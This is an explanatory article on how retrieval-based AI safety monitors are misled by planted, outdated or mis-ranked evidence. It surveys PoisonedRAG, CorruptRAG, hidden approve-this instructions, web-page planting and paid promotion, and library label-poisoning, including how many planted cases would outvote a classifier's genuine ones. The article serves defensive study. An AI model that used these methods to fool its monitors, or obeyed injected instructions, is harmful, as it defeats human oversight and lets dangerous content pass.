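# Poisoned and outdated evidence in AI safety monitors that use retrieval

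## What it means for a safety monitor to look things up

A safety monitor is an AI system that judges the output of a person or another system and returns a verdict, such as safe or unsafe. It may judge a user's message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a post on a social network, or an action an AI agent is about to take. Many monitors are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots.

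Safety monitors come in several forms. A guardrail, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. *OSGuard* (2026) is a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Its monitor receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The action runs only if it is labeled allowed. A critic, or LLM judge, assesses whether an answer is true or good, and a fact-checker does much the same for a claim.

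Some monitors judge using only what the model retained from training. Others first search a collection of documents or the web and read the results. This search is called retrieval, and engineers call its use with a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieval gives the people who wrote the documents some influence over the verdict. If a document is false, out of date or a poor match for the case, the verdict can be wrong even if the monitor reads everything correctly.

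### Why builders add retrieval

A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date after which it saw no new text. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, point out that LLM judges may know little about recent events, rare entities or specialised fields, and that they give no sign in their verdicts when they are guessing. In tests on *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 78% on 70 fact-checking questions from before its cutoff and 71% on 70 questions from after it. The gap is about five questions, so it could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

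The rules a monitor applies also change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without seeing the policy behind them, so changing the policy requires retraining. OpenAI's alternative reads the policy each time it makes a judgement. The developer supplies that policy, so the model doesn't search for anything, but other builders use retrieval for the same reason. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate that updating their monitor's library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text.

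The last advantage of retrieval is that a monitor can cite the documents it uses. A moderator who sees the clause or web page behind a verdict can check the verdict, which is hard to do with only a score. But a citation only shows where the verdict came from, and the source may still be wrong.

### From the item to the verdict

The whole process fits in one line, adapted from the notation of She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*:

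v = g(x, R_k(x, D))

Here x is the item being judged, D is the corpus (the documents the monitor can search), and R_k is the retriever, which ranks the documents in D for x and returns the k highest, called the top-k documents. The monitor g takes x and these documents as input and returns the verdict v. A monitor without retrieval computes v = g(x).

The retriever needs a search query, which often differs from the item being checked. Badshah and colleagues' system judges whether an answer to a question is correct, but it searches the web using only the question. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, instead split an answer into single facts and check each by web search, so whoever wrote the answer also shapes the queries.

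The corpus a monitor searches may be a few thousand examples, a company's policy manual or the open web. Systems usually cut long texts into pieces and treat each piece as a document. One team cut English Wikipedia into nearly 28 million pieces. This can separate a paragraph from the notice at the top of its page that gives its date or withdraws it.

Ranking often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand, that an encoder model computes from a text. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training pushes the arrows of related texts to point in similar directions, so a question about kidney disease lands near a page on kidney disease even if the two share few words. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a document T for a query Q as

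S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for queries and documents, and Sim is a measure of closeness. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever computes this score across the corpus and keeps the k best. Nothing in the formula measures whether a document is true, who wrote it or whether it still applies. Other retrievers count shared words, and commercial search engines use signals of their own.

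Embedding search can also go wrong with no attacker around. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a retriever with one arrow per text cannot return every possible set of k documents unless the arrows have enough dimensions. For n documents, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n, and 2γ is the gap in score by which the chosen documents must beat the rest. With a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the bound is only 52 dimensions for k = 10, but 3,296 for k = 1,000, while most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000. For the handful of documents that a monitor normally reads, then, the theorem alone is not much of a constraint. The experiments are less comfortable. Weller and colleagues adjusted the arrows directly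 to fit the test answers, the best case any encoder could hope for, and still ran out of room much earlier than the bound requires. They also found that leading embedding models failed on a test made of sentences as simple as who likes apples. This establishes that some searches must miss, and leaves open how many of a given monitor's searches do.

The system then pastes the top-k documents into the model's input beside the item, and the model produces a verdict. Badshah and colleagues' judges answer true or false, while the judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) chooses among supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. Even when the system retrieves the right document, the model may not use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies search-equipped models that don't use available evidence, in part by having them check pairs of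 claims, one with an outdated value and one with the current value.

Some monitors don't search every time. Badshah and colleagues let the judge answer from built-in knowledge when it is confident, search when it is not, and abstain if it is still unsure afterwards. With Qwen3-14B as the judge on trivia questions and a tolerated error rate of 20%, about 45% of cases needed no search. A planted page could affect only the other cases, where the judge knows least and so has the least knowledge to contradict a false document.

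### Three kinds of material, and who chose it

The contents of D matter as much as how the monitor searches it. Some monitors retrieve labelled examples. Class-RAG, for instance, fetches the stored safe and unsafe prompts nearest to a new one. Others retrieve policy text. The hate-speech monitor in *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) does this, so its task becomes checking whether a post breaks the written policy. Critics and fact-checkers mostly retrieve factual evidence from the web or documentation.

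A monitor that retrieves policies can pick the wrong one even when every document in its library is genuine and current. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of agents' actions that sees short descriptions of the available policies, picks the ones that seem to apply, and only then reads them in full. An action that is fine in a personal workspace may need approval in a shared one, so a monitor that picks the wrong policy can return the wrong verdict even if it reads that policy correctly. The correct policy was among their 4-billion-parameter model's choices about 99.4% of the time with 10 candidates and 97.1% with 50. During training, the model selected decoy policies in under 1% of cases, but nobody had written those decoys to defeat it.

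Factual evidence is the most exposed of the three to poisoning, because a stranger can publish a web page but usually can't edit a company's policy manual, though an employee sometimes can. Operators can reduce this exposure by limiting which sources the monitor can search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares models that rely on built-in knowledge, web search, or a curated collection of article summaries, and concludes that reliable political fact-checking requires curated context even when a model can search the web.

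In all these designs the monitor does its own lookup. Retrieved text can also reach a monitor inside the item it is judging. Suppose a chatbot searches Wikipedia to answer a user, and a guardrail then screens the user's question with the Wikipedia passages already attached. The guardrail has looked up nothing. If T is the template that joins a question to its documents, its verdict is

v = g(T(x, R_k(x, D)))

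and somebody else chose D, for a different purpose. She and colleagues studied this arrangement. When a fact-checker looks something up, the documents are supposed to change its verdict, since that is why it searched. When harmless encyclopedia passages happen to sit beside a request for help with a crime, they should change nothing. The same shift in verdict may therefore be a success in the first case and a fault in the second.

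### How the documents fail

A planted, or poisoned, document is one that somebody put into the corpus D to cause a wrong verdict. The attacker changes D but not the monitor g. Zou and colleagues, who attacked question-answering systems, identified two conditions that such a document must meet. It has to rank among the top-k results for the targeted question, because the model doesn't see anything ranked lower, and it has to move the model to the answer that the attacker wants.

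An outdated, or stale, document was correct when it was published, but its validity period (the dates for which its content holds) has ended. D still contains it, which can happen without anyone having done anything wrong.

The third failure is in R_k. The corpus contains the right document, but a less suitable one ranks above it. The cause may be an ordinary search error of the kind Weller and colleagues describe, or ranking manipulation, in which someone changes a page to make it rank higher than it should. In practice the failures overlap, because a planted page must rank high enough to be retrieved before it can do harm.

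Researchers have studied some of these failures far more than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first acts. They counted 42 on poisoning the corpus, 5 on manipulating retrieval, 1 on exploiting the text after retrieval, and 16 on extracting private data. Because the survey covers attacks, it leaves out documents that are simply out of date.

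A planted document can carry false facts or hidden instructions. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses false facts, placing misinformation written as ordinary statements in the corpus, which a model then repeats as its answer. Hidden instructions are text that the model may take as a command, for example to approve whatever it is judging. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that it works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a third party who controls the data can issue instructions. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that checks on the user's message do not cover the injected text, that models tend to treat what their own retrieval system delivers as trustworthy, and that one document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. The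 terminology is not settled, and NIST also classes poisoning a knowledge base with false content as indirect prompt injection. The distinction still matters for defence, because a filter can look for text that reads like a command, while a false sentence about a drug looks like any other sentence about a drug.

### False alarms and missed harms

A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless or true, or miss a harm by passing something dangerous or false. Builders routinely accept more of one error to reduce the other. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a guardrail called Aegis-Guard. The defensive version treats borderline content as unsafe in order to miss less, while the permissive version treats it as safe in order to block less. Bad evidence can produce both errors at once.

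The drug, doses and documents in this example are made up. A critic checks what a health chatbot tells patients with kidney disease about the maximum daily dose of a drug. The current guideline sets it at 20 mg. An earlier guideline from the same medical society allowed 40 mg, but the society withdrew it after patients came to harm. A seller of the drug has also put up a professional-looking page that gives the maximum as 60 mg. In this example, the critic follows whichever document ranks first.

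| Document that ranks first | Chatbot answers 20 mg (true) | Chatbot answers 40 mg (false) | Chatbot answers 60 mg (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current guideline | supported | refuted | refuted |
| Planted page | refuted: false alarm | refuted | supported: missed harm |
| Withdrawn guideline | refuted: false alarm | supported: missed harm | refuted |

When the current guideline ranks first, every verdict is correct. The planted page makes the critic reject the correct dose and approve a dangerous one. The withdrawn guideline has the same effect with a different dose. A check on who wrote each document would catch the seller's page but miss the withdrawn guideline, because it comes from a reputable publisher and everything in it was once accepted medicine. An operator who saw only that the critic had rejected 20 mg could not tell which of the two documents caused the error. These errors can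 happen even when the corpus contains the current guideline. If the critic reads five documents and the guideline ranks sixth, the critic never sees it.

Researchers measure such effects in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of targeted cases in which the system gives the answer that the attacker wanted. If an attacker picks M cases and wants the verdict r_i in case i, then

attack success rate = (number of cases in which v_i = r_i) / M

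The measure suits planted documents, where an attacker has a goal. It counts a case as a success even if the monitor would have returned the same wrong verdict without the attack, so it is more informative when reported with the error rate on a clean corpus. It also covers only the cases the attacker chose, which may be a tiny fraction of those the monitor handles.

The flip rate needs no attacker. It is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when retrieved text is added:

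flip rate = (number of cases in which the verdicts with and without the text differ) / (number of cases)

She and her colleagues use the flip rate because it requires no correct labels. Without labels, however, it cannot distinguish improvements from mistakes, so where they have labels they separate positive flips, from wrong to right, from negative flips, from right to wrong. Some flips are just noise. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* measures this noise by giving the same judge the same claim and passages five times, changing only the order of the passages. A flip rate is hard to attribute to a document's content without knowing how often reordering alone changes the verdict.

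## How planted pages reach a monitor's search results

In the kidney-drug example, the seller's page misled the critic only because the critic read it. Before that could happen, the page had to get into the corpus and then rank among the top-k. Once read, it still had to sway the model. If p is the planted document and r is the verdict the attacker wants for item x, the chance of success is roughly

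P(success) = P(p is in D) × P(p is in R_k(x, D), given that it is in D) × P(v = r, given that the monitor reads p)

If each of the three steps worked half the time, the attack would work one time in eight. In laboratory studies, researchers usually put the planted document into the corpus themselves, so the first step always succeeds. The reported success rates therefore cover only the other two steps, usually with a much simpler retriever than a commercial search engine.

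### Routes into the corpus

The easiest way to get a page into a web corpus is to open an account on a publishing site and post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, examined this route into AI search platforms, services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search that search the web and write an answer with citations. They put 120 questions to 10 platforms, six Chinese-language and four English-language, and collected 17,211 citations. For each platform, between six and ten of the ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. The team then tried to register and post on 22 publishing platforms. On 15 of them the barriers to both were low or medium, and on 18 any review took minutes or was not noticeable. Some sites were harder to post on. Reddit, for example, asks only for an email address, but new accounts need to build up a reputation score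 before they can post freely, and its communities delete many posts.

Attackers can also plant false text in encyclopedias that anyone can edit. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but people who build datasets often work from periodic snapshots of the site. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. A monitor that searches a stored copy would keep reading the false version until its operator loaded a newer copy.

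Carlini and colleagues also found that attackers could exploit expired domains. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and decide what later users would download. The team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60. These are training sets, so the price doesn't carry over directly to retrieval. But a monitor that trusts a fixed list of websites has a similar weakness, because it will trust whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list. An attacker targeting retrieval also needs much less than 0.01% of the corpus, since a few documents on the right question are enough.

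Insiders can also plant text in shared documentation, such as a company's internal wiki. This documentation may include only one or two pages on a given point of policy, so a planted page would have few others to outrank in search results.

### Why similarity search rewards relevance

A planted document p enters the top-k for a query Q when

S(Q, p) > s_k

where s_k is the k-th highest score among the documents already there. Truth does not enter into it. Suppose the critic searches for the maximum daily dose of the drug in kidney disease. A sentence that puts the limit at 60 mg and one that puts it at 20 mg differ in a single number, so their arrows point almost the same way and both score high. The seller may even beat the guideline. A guideline covers dozens of topics and might give the dose in a table on page 40, while the seller can write a page about this one question, in the words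 that people use when they ask it.

Corpus size matters only through its effect on the threshold s_k. A million extra pages about football do not change the threshold for a question about kidney disease. The threshold rises only when the corpus has many genuine pages on exactly the same question, so a big corpus gives less protection than one might expect, and rare topics get very little.

Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as a website's reputation, and fraudsters have learned to exploit this by placing pages on reputable sites. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who planted PDF "support guides" on 14 websites that they had probably broken into, including local government portals and university pages. The PDFs repeated fake phone numbers along with common search terms. Planting them on respected domains got them into the search index and made them more likely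 to rank well.

### From five planted texts to one

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, is the best-known laboratory demonstration. It targeted question-answering systems built on models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus intended to make the system give that answer. In the harder test, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the retriever or the language model. In the easier test, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a product ships with a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default.

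Zou and colleagues call their two requirements, a high rank and a persuasive text, the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A text meets the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer when that text is its only context. They reason that a text that persuades the model on its own is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer. An earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem. Its strings of meaningless characters were retrieved for many different questions but could not make the model give a chosen answer. PoisonedRAG handles the conditions separately, using one part of each text to make it rank high and another to state the false claim.

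Zou and colleagues tested their attack on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, with a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. Five planted texts per question, about 0.0002% of the corpus, produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the targeted questions in the harder version of the test. Five rival attacks each succeeded on less than 70%. Zou and colleagues also tested two other question sets, used eight language models in all, and give 90% as their headline success rate for corpora of millions of texts.

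If the model reads only five documents, however, five planted texts can fill its search results, and it is not surprising that the model then repeats what they say. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer, which is hard to arrange and easy to notice. The paper also checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with no attack under way, using GPT-4o-mini to judge relevance. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant.

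That finding can also help an attacker, who needs only three of five documents to outnumber the two that support the truth. CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, adds only one text per question. The text presents the correct answer as out of date, which works because language models tend to trust whatever looks most recent. A second version rewrites the false claim as general knowledge, so that it also affects related questions. Across three question sets, CorruptRAG succeeded more often than the four earlier attacks it was compared with. The attacker must know the correct answer, but that is rarely difficult.

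A single planted document is harder to detect than several. Five near-identical pages on one obscure question are suspicious, but one page that disagrees with the others is normal on the web and is sometimes correct. CorruptRAG also exploits the model's sensible preference for current documents over withdrawn ones. If a monitor relies on a document's own claim to be current, anyone can publish a page that claims to be the update.

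### Planting pages on the live web

People already plant pages for AI systems to find. In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reported on a campaign known as Dark Sourcery, in which fraudsters got fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into the answers ChatGPT and Gemini gave to people asking how to reach customer support. Gizmodo reported similar findings by the security company Aurascape about Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, where people who called the fake support line reached the scammers. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers believe was built to make chatbots favor certain candidates.

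*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which journalists invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

Cases like these show that planting works on live systems, but measuring how often it works requires counting the failures too. Liu and colleagues counted both. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics across nine publishing platforms, and questioned the 10 AI search platforms about them every day for a week. One topic was a made-up concept that had never appeared on the web, another was a made-up product, and the third was an opinion on a subject that people already discussed. Each article contained distinctive invented details, so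 the team could recognise its content in an answer even without a citation.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the concept, while the other two topics mostly failed to get cited. Four Chinese platforms also cited the concept, bringing the total to eight of ten. The rates below count answers from the day each platform first cited an article on the topic.

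| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

These percentages overstate the attack's success because they exclude the platforms that never cited an article and the days before the others first did. Over the full week, across all topics and platforms, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. The table also shows that a planted page can rank without its claims appearing in answers. When people asked about products, platforms cited the planted article fairly often but almost never repeated its distinctive details.

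Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and shops, and posted three articles on each. Nine of the ten topics appeared on at least one AI search platform, and a typical topic appeared on about five. Of all the answers, 32% cited one of the planted articles and 29% repeated an invented detail.

The choice of site strongly affected whether an article surfaced. For each of five little-known places, the team published one article on a site that AI search platforms often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first every time. Among the other sites, the most successful needed 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week even after 40. Publishing more articles had a smaller effect. In a separate test on the Chinese site Sohu, an invented topic with one article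 received 24 citations, while another with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Since each quantity was tested on a different topic, some of that difference may come from the topics.

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but one platform, ByteDance's Doubao, still cited the made-up concept on each of the next four days. It was probably using a stored copy or an outdated index. A monitor could likewise keep using a false page after its publisher removes it.

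Finally, the team paid a commercial vendor $14 to promote a fake research topic. Such vendors sell generative engine optimisation, the AI-search version of pushing pages up Google's results. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts from accounts with an existing posting history. Within the hour, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. A single purchase tested on one platform can't establish a success rate, but it does show roughly how little this kind of promotion can cost.

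These tests all used search tools that answer questions. A safety monitor that used the same search services would receive the same pages, but the tests did not include a monitor's verdicts.

### Whether further searching helps

Unlike a monitor that searches only once, a search agent reads some results and then decides what to look up next, so it has a chance to discover that its first result was planted. Two 2026 studies tested search agents with planted documents. The agents recommended products in one study and answered questions in the other, so neither study tested safety monitors.

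Bi and colleagues built a closed copy of part of the web, with 72,039 real pages and 154 fake brands. They planted 770 pages, five per brand, in each of three styles. The first made a bare claim, the second worked the claim into an ordinary guide or review, and the third added apparent support such as ratings, certificates and reports. Ten agents answered 120 shopping queries under each condition, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. The researchers mainly measured how often an agent's final answer endorsed a fake brand, among cases where the agent had come across one.

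Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fake brand in 30% of such cases when the page only made a claim and in 52% when it also offered apparent support. Across all ten agents and three styles, the rates ranged from 27% to 69%.

For two of the models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, Bi and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that searched once, read the top pages and had to answer. The full agent endorsed fake brands less often, with or without a warning about planted content, which suggests that further searching does more good than harm. The advantage remained among queries where both versions came across a planted page, so differences in whether they found one don't fully explain it.

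However, Bi and colleagues found that the agents rarely ran a search to check a fake brand and then opened a new page from outside the attack. Across the ten agents, this happened in about 2% of cases, and in about 17% when the instructions warned of planted content. Better recognition of bad evidence doesn't explain the improvement very well either, since the full agents were only slightly better at it. A plausible explanation is that more searching turns up more genuine brands, which compete with the fake one. If so, the benefit would be smaller for a fact-checker investigating a single claim that few genuine pages cover.

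Apparent support also made correction less likely. Warned agents checked equally often in all three styles, but the share endorsing the fake brand rose from 29% for bare claims to 39% for supported ones. Among warned agents that first accepted a fake brand and then checked it, nine of 11 reversed their judgment when the claim was bare, and two of three did when it had support. Those counts are far too small to show much about recovery. The rise in endorsements is based on many more cases, and it suggests that an attacker who plants pages that seem to support each other can still mislead an agent that checks the claim.

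Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested agents on questions that require several facts from different documents, so a mistake in an early step can cause mistakes in later ones. Five models each answered 100 questions from each of three sets. The attack adapted over several rounds to what had worked before, and inserted forged documents directly into the agent's search results. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and the agent's reasoning used no forged material.

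On one set of 100 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88 correctly with no attack and 11 in the first round of the attack. It adopted the forgery in 24 cases. In the other 65, it detected a contradiction it could not resolve and gave no answer. These non-answers matter for monitors because an attacker who cannot get a false claim marked as supported may settle for "not enough information", particularly if the system lets content through when the monitor reaches no verdict.

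Wang and colleagues also gave the agents a description of the attacker's methods. On the same question set, this raised GLM-5.1 from 30 correct answers to 82, close to its score of 92 without an attack, but raised Qwen3-Max only from 20 to 22. The main results do not compare these agents with versions that search only once, so they provide little evidence about whether the extra searching helped. They do show that an agent can search several times and still not recover from an attack.

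### When entry is easy, and what the laboratory overstates

Planting works best when little else has been written about the question. The threshold s_k is then low, and few genuine documents remain in the top-k to contradict the planted one. The made-up concept fits this pattern, and local elections probably do too, since few outlets cover them. Novelty alone isn't enough, since the made-up product was just as new to the web and did much worse, perhaps because questions about what to buy bring up real products. Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of competition from that of the topic or the kind of question.

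Builders add retrieval to monitors to cover recent events, rare names and specialised fields, which are also the topics where planting pages is easiest. Badshah and colleagues' judge searches only when its confidence is low, so it would run most of its searches on these topics.

PoisonedRAG's 97% counts answers that gave a chosen falsehood to a question with a true answer, while the 29% in Liu and colleagues' second test counts answers that repeated any invented detail from a post about something that doesn't exist. The second result should be easier to achieve, since no genuine page contradicts the post, yet the live figure is far lower, and it was lower still for the opinion topic. Laboratory tests therefore overstate how easily a stranger's page can reach live search results, and by a wide margin when the page is on an unknown site or the subject is well covered. The gap narrows for an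 obscure subject on a favored site. For example, once Grok had begun to cite the made-up concept, it did so in 30 of 32 answers.

The researchers used newly registered accounts and no fake engagement, while the $14 vendor already had established accounts. An attacker with a budget and several months would presumably do better.

How reassuring the live results are depends on what the monitor searches. A monitor that uses a commercial search engine benefits from whatever that engine does to rank reputable sites higher. A monitor that searches its own collection by embeddings alone lacks that protection, and if an attacker can write to the collection, the laboratory figures better indicate the risk.

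## How retrieved text changes the verdicts of safety classifiers

PoisonedRAG and similar attacks targeted question-answering systems. Safety classifiers, by contrast, usually choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and their training has often covered the kinds of harm they later look up. Some resist false examples better than question-answering systems resist false facts, while others follow whatever text they retrieve.

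### A classifier that reads past verdicts

Chen and colleagues built Class-RAG at Meta in 2024. Its library of labelled examples is split into 3,484 safe prompts and 3,566 unsafe ones, drawn from CoPro, a public dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmless rewrites. Each entry holds the prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label written by a larger language model.

For each new prompt, the system fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier, Llama-3-8B, a small and now old language model, on prompts with retrieved examples attached, so it learned to use them. The model receives the four examples with the new prompt and produces a single token. The prompt's score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe".

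The team measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines two quantities:

precision = harmful prompts flagged / all prompts flagged

recall = harmful prompts flagged / all harmful prompts

A lower threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and roughly the share of harmful prompts in the test for one that guesses at random.

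On CoPro's own test prompts, retrieval made almost no difference, because the same model fine-tuned without it also scored 1.000. Retrieval helped on I2P++, a test that mixes unsafe prompts from another source with ordinary photo captions. Class-RAG scored 0.229 there with only the CoPro library. Adding 1,691 examples to the library from the validation portions of I2P++ and one other dataset raised the score to 0.791 without retraining.

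That test was a favorable one because the new examples came from the same sources as the test prompts. An operator facing a new kind of harm would rarely have so many well-matched examples at first. But fewer examples also helped. In a harder version of the test, which averaged over plain prompts and eight kinds of disguised ones, such as prompts with typos or split words, adding 212 new examples raised the score from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. The 212 examples made up about 3% of the enlarged library but produced more than half of the gain. A few well-matched entries can therefore change many verdicts, whether or not their labels are correct.

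### Reversing every label

Chen and colleagues also checked how closely the classifier follows its library. They swapped every label, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test again. Of the harmless prompts, 8,142 of 8,184 (99.49%) changed from safe to unsafe, but only 1,115 of the 9,076 harmful prompts (12.29%) changed from unsafe to safe.

They attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3. Meta trained that model not to produce harmful content, and in their view it memorised what such content looks like, so a "safe" label on a harmful example is less likely to change its verdict. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment on a model without safety training. The fine-tuning on CoPro is a weaker explanation, because it covered both harmless and harmful prompts and so gives no obvious reason why wrong labels would have less effect on only one kind.

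If the asymmetry carries over to smaller attacks, it is easier to make Class-RAG block something harmless than to get something harmful past it. Some attackers may want to block harmless content, for example to make a filter reject a rival's name or a protest slogan. A miss rate of 12% is still high for a filter, since an attacker can try many prompts and keep the ones that pass.

Chen and colleagues consider the classifier's resistance to safe examples a weakness and plan to fix it. Operators who add safe examples to reduce overblocking do need the classifier to follow them. But a classifier that follows an operator's safe examples more readily would probably follow an attacker's more readily too.

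### From a whole library to a few entries

Reversing the library's labels is much more drastic than planting a few entries, because all four examples retrieved for every prompt carried wrong labels. Someone who plants "safe" entries can fill only the two places for safe examples. The two unsafe places still go to genuine harmful examples with correct labels, so the classifier sees conflicting evidence, which should weaken the attack.

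Planting could be stronger in other ways. An attacker can copy the target prompt almost word for word, so the false example is a closer match than most entries in the reversed library were. The attacker can also include a persuasive explanation, whereas Chen and colleagues had removed the explanations. Planted entries affect only prompts similar to them, so the classifier's overall accuracy would hardly change, and an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

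Researchers do not appear to have published a test of how many of a safety classifier's verdicts change when someone plants a few mislabelled entries in its library. Two papers from November 2026 offer indirect evidence.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models that read a text and give a probability to each option on a list. The tasks were to sort users' requests by intent, classify legal clauses and choose software tools, so none of the verdicts concerned safety. Before each decision, the system retrieved similar labelled examples from a pool, and Bodner gave some examples in the pool plausible but wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, a commercial model called Jev lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and still did much better than without examples. It lost 7.0 points at 30% and 19.3 at 50%, though the tests at 10% and 50% left out the legal clauses. Six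 other models lost 12.6 points on average at 30%, and four of them did worse than without examples.

Bodner scattered those errors across the pool, whereas an attacker would concentrate them on the cases that matter. Another of Bodner's experiments is closer to such an attack. It used easy items that came with three correct examples, and Jev got about 92% of them right. Giving one of the three examples a wrong label lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, two by 11.4, and all three by 38.2. In a related experiment, wrong labels that all named the same wrong option lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than wrong labels spread over several. A classifier that chooses between safe and unsafe has only one wrong option, so every wrong label supports the same wrong answer.

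The steepest loss came when the last correct example disappeared. Class-RAG prevents this for harmful prompts, the case that matters most, by always reserving two places for examples labelled unsafe. Nobody has tested how much protection this gives.

CaseLaw, a later classifier, has no reserved places. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built it at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu to grade posts that may stir up hostility between men and women. It retrieves the 16 most similar past cases, and each one that is similar enough casts a vote for its own label. The label with the most votes wins, and no language model reviews the result. If m planted cases with the same label are among the 16 and all qualify to vote, they are certain to win when

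m > 16/2

so nine are always enough. Fewer will do if the genuine cases disagree among themselves or are not similar enough to vote.

Lu and colleagues measured the effects of a lopsided or repetitive library, though they did not plant cases. When a quarter of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library, the average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) over the four risk levels fell from 83.8 to 81.8. When three quarters did, it fell to 69.5. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A quiet attack would distort the library far less, and we can infer little from these averages about the effect of a handful of near-copies around one target.

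CaseLaw also adds cases to its library from the posts it handles, so an attacker may be able to poison the library. Moderators check a sample from each batch of logged cases and admit the batch if at least 95% of the sampled labels are right. An attacker could keep submitting variants of a harmful post, and any that the system wrongly passed would be logged as "safe". If these mislabelled cases made up 1% of a batch, the batch would almost certainly be admitted. The check is sensible against careless labelling but was not designed to stop deliberate poisoning. Bodner also found that correcting the labels in a random tenth of a noisy pool regained only 0.7 points of accuracy, which suggests that random checks recover little of what bad labels take away.

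Other designs have different weak points. In *RAR* (2025), the operator seeds the database with flagged documents that resemble harmful questions, and the system rejects queries that match them closely enough. An attacker who plants another flagged document can only cause more rejections. To get a harmful question through, the attacker would have to plant unflagged documents that displace the flagged ones from the search results.

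### Verdicts that follow the policy text

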